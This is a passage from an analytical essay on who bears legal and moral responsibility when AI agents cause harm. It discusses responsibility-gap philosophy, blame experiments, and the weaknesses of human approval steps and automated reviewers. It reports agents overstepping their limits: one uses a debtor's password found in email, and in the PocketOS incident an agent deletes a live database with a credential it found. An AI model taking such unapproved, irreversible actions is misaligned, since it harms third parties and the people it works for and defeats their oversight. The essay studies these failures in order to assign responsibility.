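Mukherjee and Chang doubt that responsibility can pass cleanly from the user to the developer. They argue that the law can usually assign responsibility if either the user has firm control or the developer can foresee the harm. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to edit a contract controls the result. The developer of a medical diagnosis tool may have little say in how a hospital uses it, but can predict that a wrong diagnosis will hurt a patient.

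An agent with "fluid agency" chooses its steps partly by chance, responds to everything that has happened earlier in the task, and adapts to its user's preferences. The user therefore cannot direct every step, and the developer may not know what the agent will end up doing. For example, a lawyer might start by using an agent to draft contracts and gradually begin using it for financial forecasts. The user could then stop being responsible without the developer becoming responsible.

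In high-risk fields, Mukherjee and Chang would impose strict liability on developers and expand the liability of organisations that deploy agents, with a reduction for those that followed good safety practices. For common but less serious harms, they suggest compensation funds that pay regardless of who was at fault.

They are right about the gap, but they exaggerate how often a court would need to separate the human's contribution from the machine's. That question is central to copyright, which they also discuss, because somebody has to be the author. In a negligence case, a judge asks who failed to take a reasonable precaution. Even if nobody knows exactly why the PocketOS agent chose the credential it found, the judge can ask why a single command could delete both the live database and its backups. Their proposal is most useful when everyone took reasonable care and the agent did harm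 anyway.

### Why an agent is harder to certify than a car

A self-driving car has one task, so people can measure how well it performs. The British consultation cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. The London Assembly Transport Committee was still not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's complicated roads. An AI agent might collect debts one day and prepare tax returns the next, and good results on one job are much weaker evidence of how well it will do the other.

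No authority certifies general-purpose agents as the British Act requires for cars. Interface accepts that users therefore have a larger duty to choose a suitable agent, and developers a larger duty to explain what their agents can safely do.

An agent usually has more time than a self-driving car to hand control back to a human. A car on a motorway may need a driver within seconds, but an agent about to log in to a debtor's account can usually wait a few days. It is harder for the agent to know when to ask. A car's authorisation sets out where it may drive itself, and software can detect the end of a motorway. The instruction "Recover the overdue invoices" contains no such boundary, and the agent that used the debtor's password went ahead without asking.

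The user of a general agent also chooses far more than a passenger does. A passenger picks a destination and decides whether to switch the feature on, while the firm with the overdue invoices picked the task, gave the agent access to its mailbox, and could decide how closely to supervise it. Interface shares Kolt's worry that tying liability to control would reward people for giving up control, and wants a rule that leaves neither side "fully off the hook".

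A court could deal with this by asking why the user had so little control. A firm has a good excuse if the developer sold it an agent with no way to limit logins, but not if the firm itself switched the limits off. The British car laws make a similar distinction by denying immunity to people who tamper with the vehicle. This approach also fits the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a developer, a deployer or both would probably be liable for the foreseeable kinds of harm an agent causes.

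### Dividing the debtor's loss

Suppose the agent's transfer left the debtor unable to pay its staff on time, and the delay cost the debtor £10,000. Suppose a court also found that the firm and the developers owed the debtor a duty of care, and that every party with a share in the table had been careless. The percentages are illustrative; no court has set them, and a judge might choose quite different ones.

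| Autonomy | What happened | Firm | Developers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An employee ordered the login and transfer | 100% | 0% | The firm chose both the goal and the means |
| Medium | The firm asked for payment, and the agent had no setting to restrict its use of passwords | 40% | 60% | The developers left out an obvious safeguard, but the firm gave an open instruction and access to old email |
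| Medium | The firm asked for payment after switching off a prompt that appears before each login | 85% | 15% | The firm gave up control that it had |
| High | The firm asked only for filing, and the agent formed the goal of collecting debts | 20% | 80% | The firm had little reason to expect debt collection, but gave a filing agent a web browser it didn't need |

In both of the middle rows, the agent chose to use the password and nobody checked. The shares differ because the developers removed the human from the decision in one case and the firm did in the other.

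In England, the debtor could normally claim the full £10,000 from any one liable defendant, and that defendant could then recover the others' shares from them. Under a rule like Florida's, the debtor would have to collect each defendant's share separately, and would lose the developers' 60% if the developers had gone bankrupt.

The last row depends heavily on the assumption that somebody was careless. If nobody was, the debtor would probably recover nothing in negligence. A self-driving car's insurer, by contrast, would pay an injured pedestrian even if nobody had been careless. Interface suggests a similar arrangement for agents, in which an insurer would compensate the victim promptly and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

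## Does moral responsibility run out where the agent decides, and what do people think?

Humans can still be morally responsible when an AI agent made the last decision, since someone may deserve blame for giving it the power to do harm. But if everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a problem. In experiments, people blame a user less when the agent chose the harmful method, but they still blame humans, especially the developer.

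Blame is harder to justify than civil liability. The law can make a careful employer pay for an employee's mistake, but it would be unfair to blame that employer.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. One of his examples is an office lift that learns from how people move around a building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Because the lift changes its own settings as it learns, the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

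The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what could happen.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine, or enough knowledge of what it will do.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Matthias supports the claim about lost control by describing how programming has changed. Traditional programmers write every line and can find and correct their errors. People who train a neural network cannot read what it has learned, so they have to infer it from the network's answers to tests. A machine that keeps learning while it works will also make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. Matthias argues that statistics do not solve the problem, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best does not tell anyone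 what a particular lift will do on a particular morning.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to current AI agents because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. But complete control is too high a standard, since nobody has it over a dog or an employee either. We still blame people who let a dangerous dog loose in a playground.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and in any case an autonomous system can make choices they did not predict. The commanding officer took a risk, as with artillery that may land in the wrong place, but Sparrow thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses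 its own targets. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way we would care about. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because justice in war requires that someone can answer for each death.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for a commander to control and understand too little to deserve blame. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also compared AI to a child, but as a reason to keep an adult liable. The Taskforce's use of the comparison is more convincing. Most of us would blame a commander who sent armed children into a village, and we would blame him more because he knew he could not control them.

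### Blame for the decision to delegate

That commander is to blame for a decision he did control. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) makes a similar point about machines. A military commander who has enough training and knowledge, and still sends an unpredictable system on a mission, can be culpable for the civilian deaths it causes. So can a manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do.

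According to this reply, people are responsible for a harm if they controlled the decision to use the machine and knew, or should have known, about the general danger. They need not have controlled the machine's particular act. Matthias comes close to conceding this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but for an injured person it may be the main one. The firm with the overdue invoices chose to give an agent a vague instruction and years of email, even though it did not choose to use the debtor's password.

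The reply works only if the decision to delegate was careless or otherwise wrong. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Suppose it tells a healthy woman that she has cancer. She suffers badly, but it is hard to find anyone who did wrong, because the clinic may have been right to use the program and the designers may have made the best choice available.

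The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody is to blame in some such cases, but deny that this is a moral problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and we still build bridges. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain, Simpson and Müller would accept these gaps in responsibility if the technology reduced the overall risk, minimised the risk to each person, and failed as rarely as technically feasible.

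Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers agree on standards of care for bridges, while the standards for AI are still disputed. They also worry about letting technical experts decide how much risk the public should accept. Both objections are reasonable, but they concern how to identify the acceptable gaps. Simpson and Müller are right that some harms are nobody's fault, with or without AI.

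*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap "a mirage". It argues that a system has either the full capacity to govern itself by norms or none, so current AI cannot take a partial share of responsibility away from humans. This is a good answer to a company that wants to share the blame with its software, but it does not answer Sparrow, who already agrees that machines cannot bear responsibility. He argues that humans may lack it too, and the software's lack of responsibility does not prove that humans bear all of it.

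### Control without a hand on the controls

Another reply is that autonomous machines do not necessarily remove human control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. They base their account on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which also inspired Matthias's idea of control.

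A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if they did. They give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon with a similar flaw might distinguish soldiers from civilians correctly in every test and then fail in a different landscape.

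The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and why others might hold that person responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

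The agent that used the debtor's password probably failed the tracking condition, because it did not respond to the firm's good reasons not to enter other people's accounts. Responsibility might still trace back to a manager who connected the agent to the mailbox without finding out what it could do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly expect pilots to check that an aircraft's automatic systems will let them do their duty. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, so responsibility may trace back to an engineer or inspector instead.

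The reply refutes the claim that autonomy always removes control, because an agent could choose its own methods and still respect the reasons that matter to people. It does not show that current agents do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions as requirements for designers, and a system that doesn't meet them may leave the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

### Four gaps in place of one

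Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that lack of knowledge and control can excuse people from blame. But they point out that "responsibility" has several meanings, and that a blameless person may still owe others something.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car crashes in a way that nobody individually could have predicted or prevented |
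| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to the people it affects | A doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to citizens | A government relies on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as part of their job | Engineers think only about a system's technical benefits |

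This weakens the step from "nobody is to blame" to "nobody is responsible". The clinic that wrongly told a woman she had cancer may not deserve blame, but it should explain what happened and try to prevent a repeat. Strict liability would get her compensation but not an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that large bureaucracies produced gaps in blame long before machines could learn. However, dividing the problem into four does not close the gap in culpability, so a bereaved family that wants to know who did wrong may still have no answer.

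### Taking responsibility without fault

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every act in a military conflict. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for what autonomous robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites a related proposal by the philosopher Trystan Goetze, who bases vicarious responsibility on people's "moral entanglement" with what a system does.

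These proposals deny that responsibility always requires control, and they succeed for some kinds of responsibility. A general can promise in advance to explain what went wrong, apologise, compensate the victims and resign. But her promise cannot make her guilty of a massacre that she did not intend and took every reasonable step to prevent. Imprisoning her for it would still be unfair, though she would have less reason to complain than an officer who had made no such promise.

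The arrangement also works only if the volunteer can still be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep running after their owners die, and agents whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies. These cases differ morally, because a hidden controller may deserve all the blame and the only difficulty is finding them, while a dead owner cannot explain or repair anything, even if their careless instructions caused the harm.

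### Five experiments about a hacked bank

The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned under leading theories and how much should be assigned according to "robust intuitions", so ordinary people's intuitions are part of the philosophical question.

Carro and Lagnado tested these intuitions in five online experiments with British and American participants. Everyone read a story in which either an AI or a human hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party.

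In the first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and did not suggest any crime. On average, participants rated the AI 80 for causation and 78 for blame, and rated Brown 42 and 45. Autonomy came up in 20% of their explanations, and intention or foreseeability in 26%.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, compared low, medium and high autonomy. Participants rated Brown's causal role at 82 when he ordered the hack, 51 when he asked only for money, and 48 when the AI also set the goal. The difference between the last two was not significant.

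So participants distinguished sharply between a user who ordered the crime and one who did not, but hardly between a user who set an innocent goal and one who set none. Autonomy may not explain all of the first difference, because the story also called Brown "malicious" when he ordered the hack. A fairer test would keep his intentions the same and vary only how much the AI decided.

The third experiment, with 160 participants, swapped the roles of the human and the AI. When an AI asked Brown to make money and he chose to hack the bank, participants rated him 93 for causation and 94 for blame. An AI that made the same choice in the earlier experiment was rated 80 and 74. People also gave a higher causal rating to a human who made the vague request (51) than to an AI that did so (27).

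The fourth and fifth experiments each had about 160 people. One added the AI's developer to the story, and the other split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The table gives the average causal ratings from these two experiments and the second one.

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack | 82 | 62 | Not in the story |
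| User asked only for money | 51 | 80 | Not in the story |
| AI set the goal too | 48 | 78 | Not in the story |
| User ordered the hack; developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User asked only for money; developer had not tested properly | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| User ordered the hack; AI in two parts | 89 | Model 52, tool 57 | Not in the story |
| User asked only for money; AI in two parts | 25 | Model 69, tool 78 | Not in the story |

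When Brown had asked only for money, adding a careless developer to the story lowered his rating from 51 to 38, even though the new story also made him look worse. He had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it. The AI's rating did not change significantly. The statistical evidence is weak, because the fall in Brown's rating was only just significant and a direct test did not show that the developer's presence affected his rating more than the AI's. When he had ordered the hack, his causal rating did not fall at all.

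Participants gave the developer almost the same causal rating whether it had released the AI despite a warning or had failed to test it properly. The blame ratings were also similar, at 78 and 82. Lawyers would usually treat a developer more severely if it knew of the danger.

Dividing the AI into two parts lowered Brown's rating even more, from 51 to 25, although he had done the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across more parties when they can see more of them. They also report that the AI's rating fell from 80 to 69, but 69 is the rating of the language model alone. The average for the AI's two parts is about 74, so that fall is doubtful. The comparisons between experiments are also between separately recruited groups, whose average age was about 38 in the second experiment and 45 or 46 in the later ones.

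Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible even when the AI chose the crime. The results do show that people don't treat an agent's choice as a complete excuse for everyone else. But Matthias argued that blaming humans for such acts would be unfair, which could be true even if people blame them anyway. If a gap is a mismatch between theory and intuition, it requires strong intuitions that someone is to blame. Participants also put a great deal of blame on the AI, which cannot apologise or pay compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn, following John Danaher, that people without a fair target for blame may look for a scapegoat.

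### Where other studies agree and disagree

The earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review differ on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision in farming, which fits the role-swapping experiment. But Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that people blamed humans and machines roughly equally in healthcare. People may expect different things of machines in different jobs, so the results about bank hacking may not apply to a hospital or a car.

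Joo (2024) found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. If this effect is general, a company could reduce the blame on its staff by giving its agent a name and a personality, without changing what the agent does.

Delegation can also change how the person delegating behaves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying was profitable. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16% chose full honesty when they could instead give a machine a general goal, ranging from accuracy to profit, which let them get it to cheat without telling it to lie.

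This makes the lower ratings for vague instructions more troubling. Some people who ask only for results are innocent, as Brown seemed to be. Others may prefer a vague instruction because it gets them a dishonest result while letting them feel, and appear, less responsible. The experiments involved small sums and no obvious victim, so they do not show how many managers would accept a serious crime on these terms. But they are a good reason to ask what a user hoped the agent would do, as well as what the user typed.

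### Why the ratings do not predict verdicts

The ratings cannot be read as shares of fault. When Brown asked only for money and the developer had not tested properly, the average causal ratings for Brown, the AI and the developer were 38, 73 and 82, which add up to 193. A jury dividing fault must assign percentages that add up to 100, and it cannot make the AI pay. The Florida jury in the Tesla case, for example, divided the fault only between the driver and the company. Nobody knows whether participants asked to reassign the AI's share would have given it to Brown, the developer or both.

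A court also asks different questions. A juror may think Brown helped cause the losses but still decide he took reasonable care. If the defendant owed the victim no duty, a judge may dismiss the claim before the jury considers causation. In England, judges usually decide civil cases without a jury.

The participants knew for certain what had happened because they read it in the story. In a real trial, the developer might deny that better tests would have revealed the danger, and Brown might deny expecting anything illegal. Jurors hear both sides, receive instructions on the law and argue with each other before deciding. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that their method records what people say they think rather than what they do. People who read the same story also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show.

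The experiments may still help lawyers decide how to present a case. A user's lawyer might describe the model, the tools and the developer's tests separately, since participants gave Brown lower ratings when the story included more parties. The victim's lawyer might describe the agent as a single product that the user chose to switch on. A mock trial could test whether the difference in ratings persists after jurors hear evidence, receive legal instructions and deliberate for an hour.

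## Does an approval step keep a human responsible?

An approval step keeps a human properly responsible only if that person could understand the request and refuse it. Otherwise, the person who clicked "approve" may take the blame for a decision that other people largely shaped.

An approval can make the approver legally responsible for the act. It may also release people earlier in the chain, such as the agent's developer, from responsibility, because an informed human has now made the decision.

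### What approval does to the approver

Suppose the agent in the invoice example had stopped before using the debtor's password and asked the office manager, "Log in to this customer's account with the password from their email, and transfer £4,000?" Suppose the manager had clicked "approve".

The agent still produced the plan, but a human has now chosen it, so the case is much closer to the version in which an employee ordered the login. If the manager knew that the debtor hadn't agreed, that meets the Computer Misuse Act's knowledge requirement. The debtor's civil claim also becomes easier, because the firm can be vicariously liable for a manager's wrong.

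Now suppose the message had been "Continue with payment recovery?" The manager's click would have added very little to the open instruction the firm had already given, because nobody mentioned a login.

If the message was clear but the manager didn't read it, the result depends on the type of case. Contract law is the strictest. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and the court held her to its terms when the machine didn't work. A manager who approves an agent's order for a thousand chairs without noticing the number will probably have to take the chairs. In a negligence case, approving without reading may be careless. In a prosecution for unauthorised access, not having read the message helps the manager, unless they suspected what it contained and avoided looking.

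An approval also covers only what the person agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that checks a coding agent's actions. When the reviewer let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's earlier words as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A court would have a similar problem deciding what the manager had agreed to if the manager approved one login and the agent then entered forty more accounts.

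### When approval protects the developer

In 1983 Susan Hollis received silicone breast implants made by Dow Corning. Her surgeon, Dr Birch, did not warn her that they could rupture after the operation. One had ruptured by 1985, and she suffered years of pain and further surgery, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Duty to warn*.

A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who use its product about the dangers. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, it can sometimes instead warn an expert between it and the user, such as a doctor. In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the rule could apply to implants but still held Dow liable. Justice La Forest wrote that the rule protects a manufacturer only if the doctor's knowledge approximates its own. Dow had not adequately warned the surgeon, Dr Birch, about the risk of rupture.

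Although Hollis did not have to prove that Dr Birch would have passed on a better warning, she did have to prove that she would have refused the implants if she had known the risk. Boivin criticises the majority in *Factual Causation in the Law of Manufacturer Failure to Warn* for overlooking the difficulties of deciding causation this way. The same difficulties would arise with an approver, since almost anyone will say after a disaster that they would have refused if the message had been better.

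If courts applied this reasoning to AI agents, a developer could rely on an approval only if the approver knew roughly what the developer knew. A developer that had seen its agent misuse passwords in testing, but whose approval message read only "Allow web access?", would be in much the same position as Dow. A court might reasonably be stricter with the developer than with Dow, because a surgeon owes the patient a duty of care and the patient agrees to the operation, whereas the office manager works for the other side and the debtor agreed to nothing.

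Someone earlier in the chain of responsibility can be released from liability when a person later in the chain knows that a particular object is dangerous and keeps it in use. In the English case *Taylor v Rover Co Ltd* (1966), a splinter from a badly hardened chisel injured a worker's eye. His employer knew that the same chisel had already splintered and hurt someone, but left it in use. The court held the employer liable, not the company that had hardened the steel.

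A user's general awareness of danger is not enough to relieve a supplier of liability. In *Bow Valley Husky (Bermuda) Ltd v Saint John Shipbuilding Ltd* (1997), a Canadian case about a fire on an oil rig, the shipbuilder argued that the rig's owner knew as much as it did about a flammable pipe covering. Justice McLachlin held that the supplier remains liable unless the user knew enough to understand the risk fully and willingly accepted it. Most people know that AI agents make mistakes, but that doesn't mean they have accepted the risk of a particular break-in.

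A developer's advertising could also weaken its argument. According to Mondaq's *Be careful what you wish for*, New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to apply the learned intermediary rule to a drug company that had advertised directly to patients, although no other American court appears to have followed that ruling. Similarly, a developer that sells an agent as something to leave running overnight is in a weak position to argue that it relied on a careful human to check each step.

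### Do people read what they approve?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion and discount evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The system was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice.

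*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a smaller gap. Clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right answer and 40% when it suggested the wrong one.

The bias does not appear everywhere. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help, so the doctors did not seem to be copying its assessments. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developers and employers control much of this.

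Someone who supervises an agent may have to answer hundreds of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a similar figure, 97.1%, for Amazon's coding agent. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rates don't prove that users are careless.

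To test this more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results while promoting an automated alternative, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Neither fact easily explains why the testers became less careful as the session went on.

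New users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often, so some of them have switched from checking each request to watching the work as a whole.

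Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after controlling for how often and how long they had used agents. The developers were estimating their own habits and the sample was not representative, but the results are a reason not to assume that better-informed users will pay more attention.

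People seem to engage more when they are asked to approve something they can judge. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users may have rejected a plan because they disliked it, not because they noticed a danger, but they had evidently read it.

### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

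One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although other people had designed the misleading panel they relied on.

A person who approves an agent's actions can be in a similar position. Someone else has usually decided how many requests arrive, what they contain and how quickly they must be handled. Suppose a clerk has 300 requests to clear before lunch and a boss who complains whenever the agent is waiting. The clerk can click "refuse", but doesn't have the time or authority to use that power properly.

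*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on research into automation to argue that people who supervise capable systems gradually lose the skills and awareness they need to intervene. It calls on developers to design approval requests that help people think, and on employers to rotate supervisors and train them to notice fatigue.

However, the nearest human is sometimes at fault. The safety driver in Tempe was looking at her phone, and a manager who switches off warnings to save time does so by choice. Elish's idea justifies looking further up the supply chain, but it doesn't excuse everyone at the bottom.

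Under the duty-based approach to intervening acts, if developers should design approval steps to cope with tired and distracted people, a tired person's click cannot break the chain of responsibility. Similarly, the decorator who left the door unlocked was still responsible after the thief entered. The recent evidence strengthens this argument, because a company that knows testers missed most of the dangerous commands will struggle to argue that a careless approval was unforeseeable.

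### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's live database, and nobody at the company had a chance to refuse. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud platform. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane describes how the agent used a credential that the company had created for managing website addresses. Crane did not know that the credential could also be used to delete stored data.

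Crane wrote that Railway's credentials could not be restricted, but Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that narrower types existed and that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose. The types he describes mostly limit a credential to one workspace or project, so a credential that covered the live project might still have been able to delete its data.

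Railway's website allowed customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. The agent instead sent its command through Railway's interface for other software, where deletions took effect immediately. The backups that PocketOS could see were stored in the same place as the database and were deleted with it. On Saturday, car rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway had backups elsewhere and restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

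| Missing safeguard | Who could have supplied it | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A credential with no power over live data | Railway, by offering one and explaining it clearly | Yes |
| Storing the credential where the agent couldn't read it | PocketOS | Yes, unless the agent found another |
| Human approval before the agent ran the command | Cursor and PocketOS, through the tool's settings | Only if the person recognised the danger |
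| A 48-hour delay on every deletion | Railway | Yes; PocketOS could have undone the deletion |
| Accessible backups in a separate place | Railway or PocketOS | It would have shortened the disruption |

Crane did not say which approval setting was on. A reply about another deletion, in the Cursor forum thread *Critical incident*, explains that the agent runs destructive commands without confirmation if the user has turned on automatic running.

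Even an approval step might not have prevented the deletion. The command identified the storage volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and the agent had guessed that deleting it would affect only the test environment. A developer reading that command might well have made the same guess. To make an informed decision, the developer would have needed a warning such as "This will delete your live database and its backups", and Railway was in the best position to provide it.

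The delay was a better safeguard because it didn't depend on anyone spotting the mistake in advance. Railway has since added it to the channel the agent used.

### Every action, some actions, or limits in advance

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a human to approve every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a hundred harmless requests can make the reviewer miss the dangerous one that follows. This also creates a legal problem, because the firm collects hundreds of approvals that seem to show a human in control, although the human may have read hardly any of them.

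An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible or high-stakes actions makes better use of people's attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. But the agent alone should not decide which actions need approval. The PocketOS agent wrongly treated its deletion as limited to a test environment. Reducing the number of requests is also not enough by itself, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

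Some companies therefore give users more than a choice between yes and no. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's platform for building agents can ask the user to confirm an action or return control so that the user can change the details before the agent acts. Someone who has to enter a payment amount is more likely to notice a mistake in it than someone who only has to approve the payment.

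Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone staying alert. The firm with the overdue invoices could have let its agent read and send email but blocked it from logging in to other people's accounts. A manager can set that limit without time pressure and without knowing which password the agent might find.

Limits fail if they are too generous or if people misunderstand them, as Crane did. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, and many of these permissions allowed practically anything.

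Companies are also replacing human approval with automated review. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this the default in Claude Code. Its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with human testers, but Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. With automated review, no human approver can be blamed for a particular action, so a court would have to look at the developer's choice of reviewer and default settings, and at the user's decision to rely on them. That seems more honest than treating an approval clicked out of habit as a considered decision.

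### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

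In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 would not normally cover a coding agent like PocketOS's or an agent that chases invoices, because those uses are not on the Act's high-risk list. It also does not settle who pays when oversight fails, although a developer that ignored the article would find it harder to show that its design was reasonable.

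Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers a wider range of agents but is voluntary. The government launched it on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, so companies can follow it now but face no compliance deadline.

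Singapore's framework for agentic AI asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they start using it. They should then define "significant checkpoints" for human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. This order is sensible because an agent that cannot reach live data does not need an approval step for deleting it. The framework also recommends audits and real-time monitoring to counter automation bias, and a clear division of responsibilities within the organisation and in its contracts with suppliers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

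### Four ways to approve the same login

The firm's agent might ask for approval before it uses the debtor's password, or the firm might have already tried to prevent such logins. The table shows who should be answerable for the loss in four versions of the case. No court has yet decided a case like this.

| What happened before the login | The firm and its manager | The developers |
|---|---|---|
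| The manager read a clear request, had time to consider it and was free to refuse | Answerable for choosing the login | Largely released, if they had disclosed what they knew about the danger |
| The request was only "Continue?" | The firm is answerable for its open instruction; the manager did not choose the login | Still answerable for leaving out the important fact |
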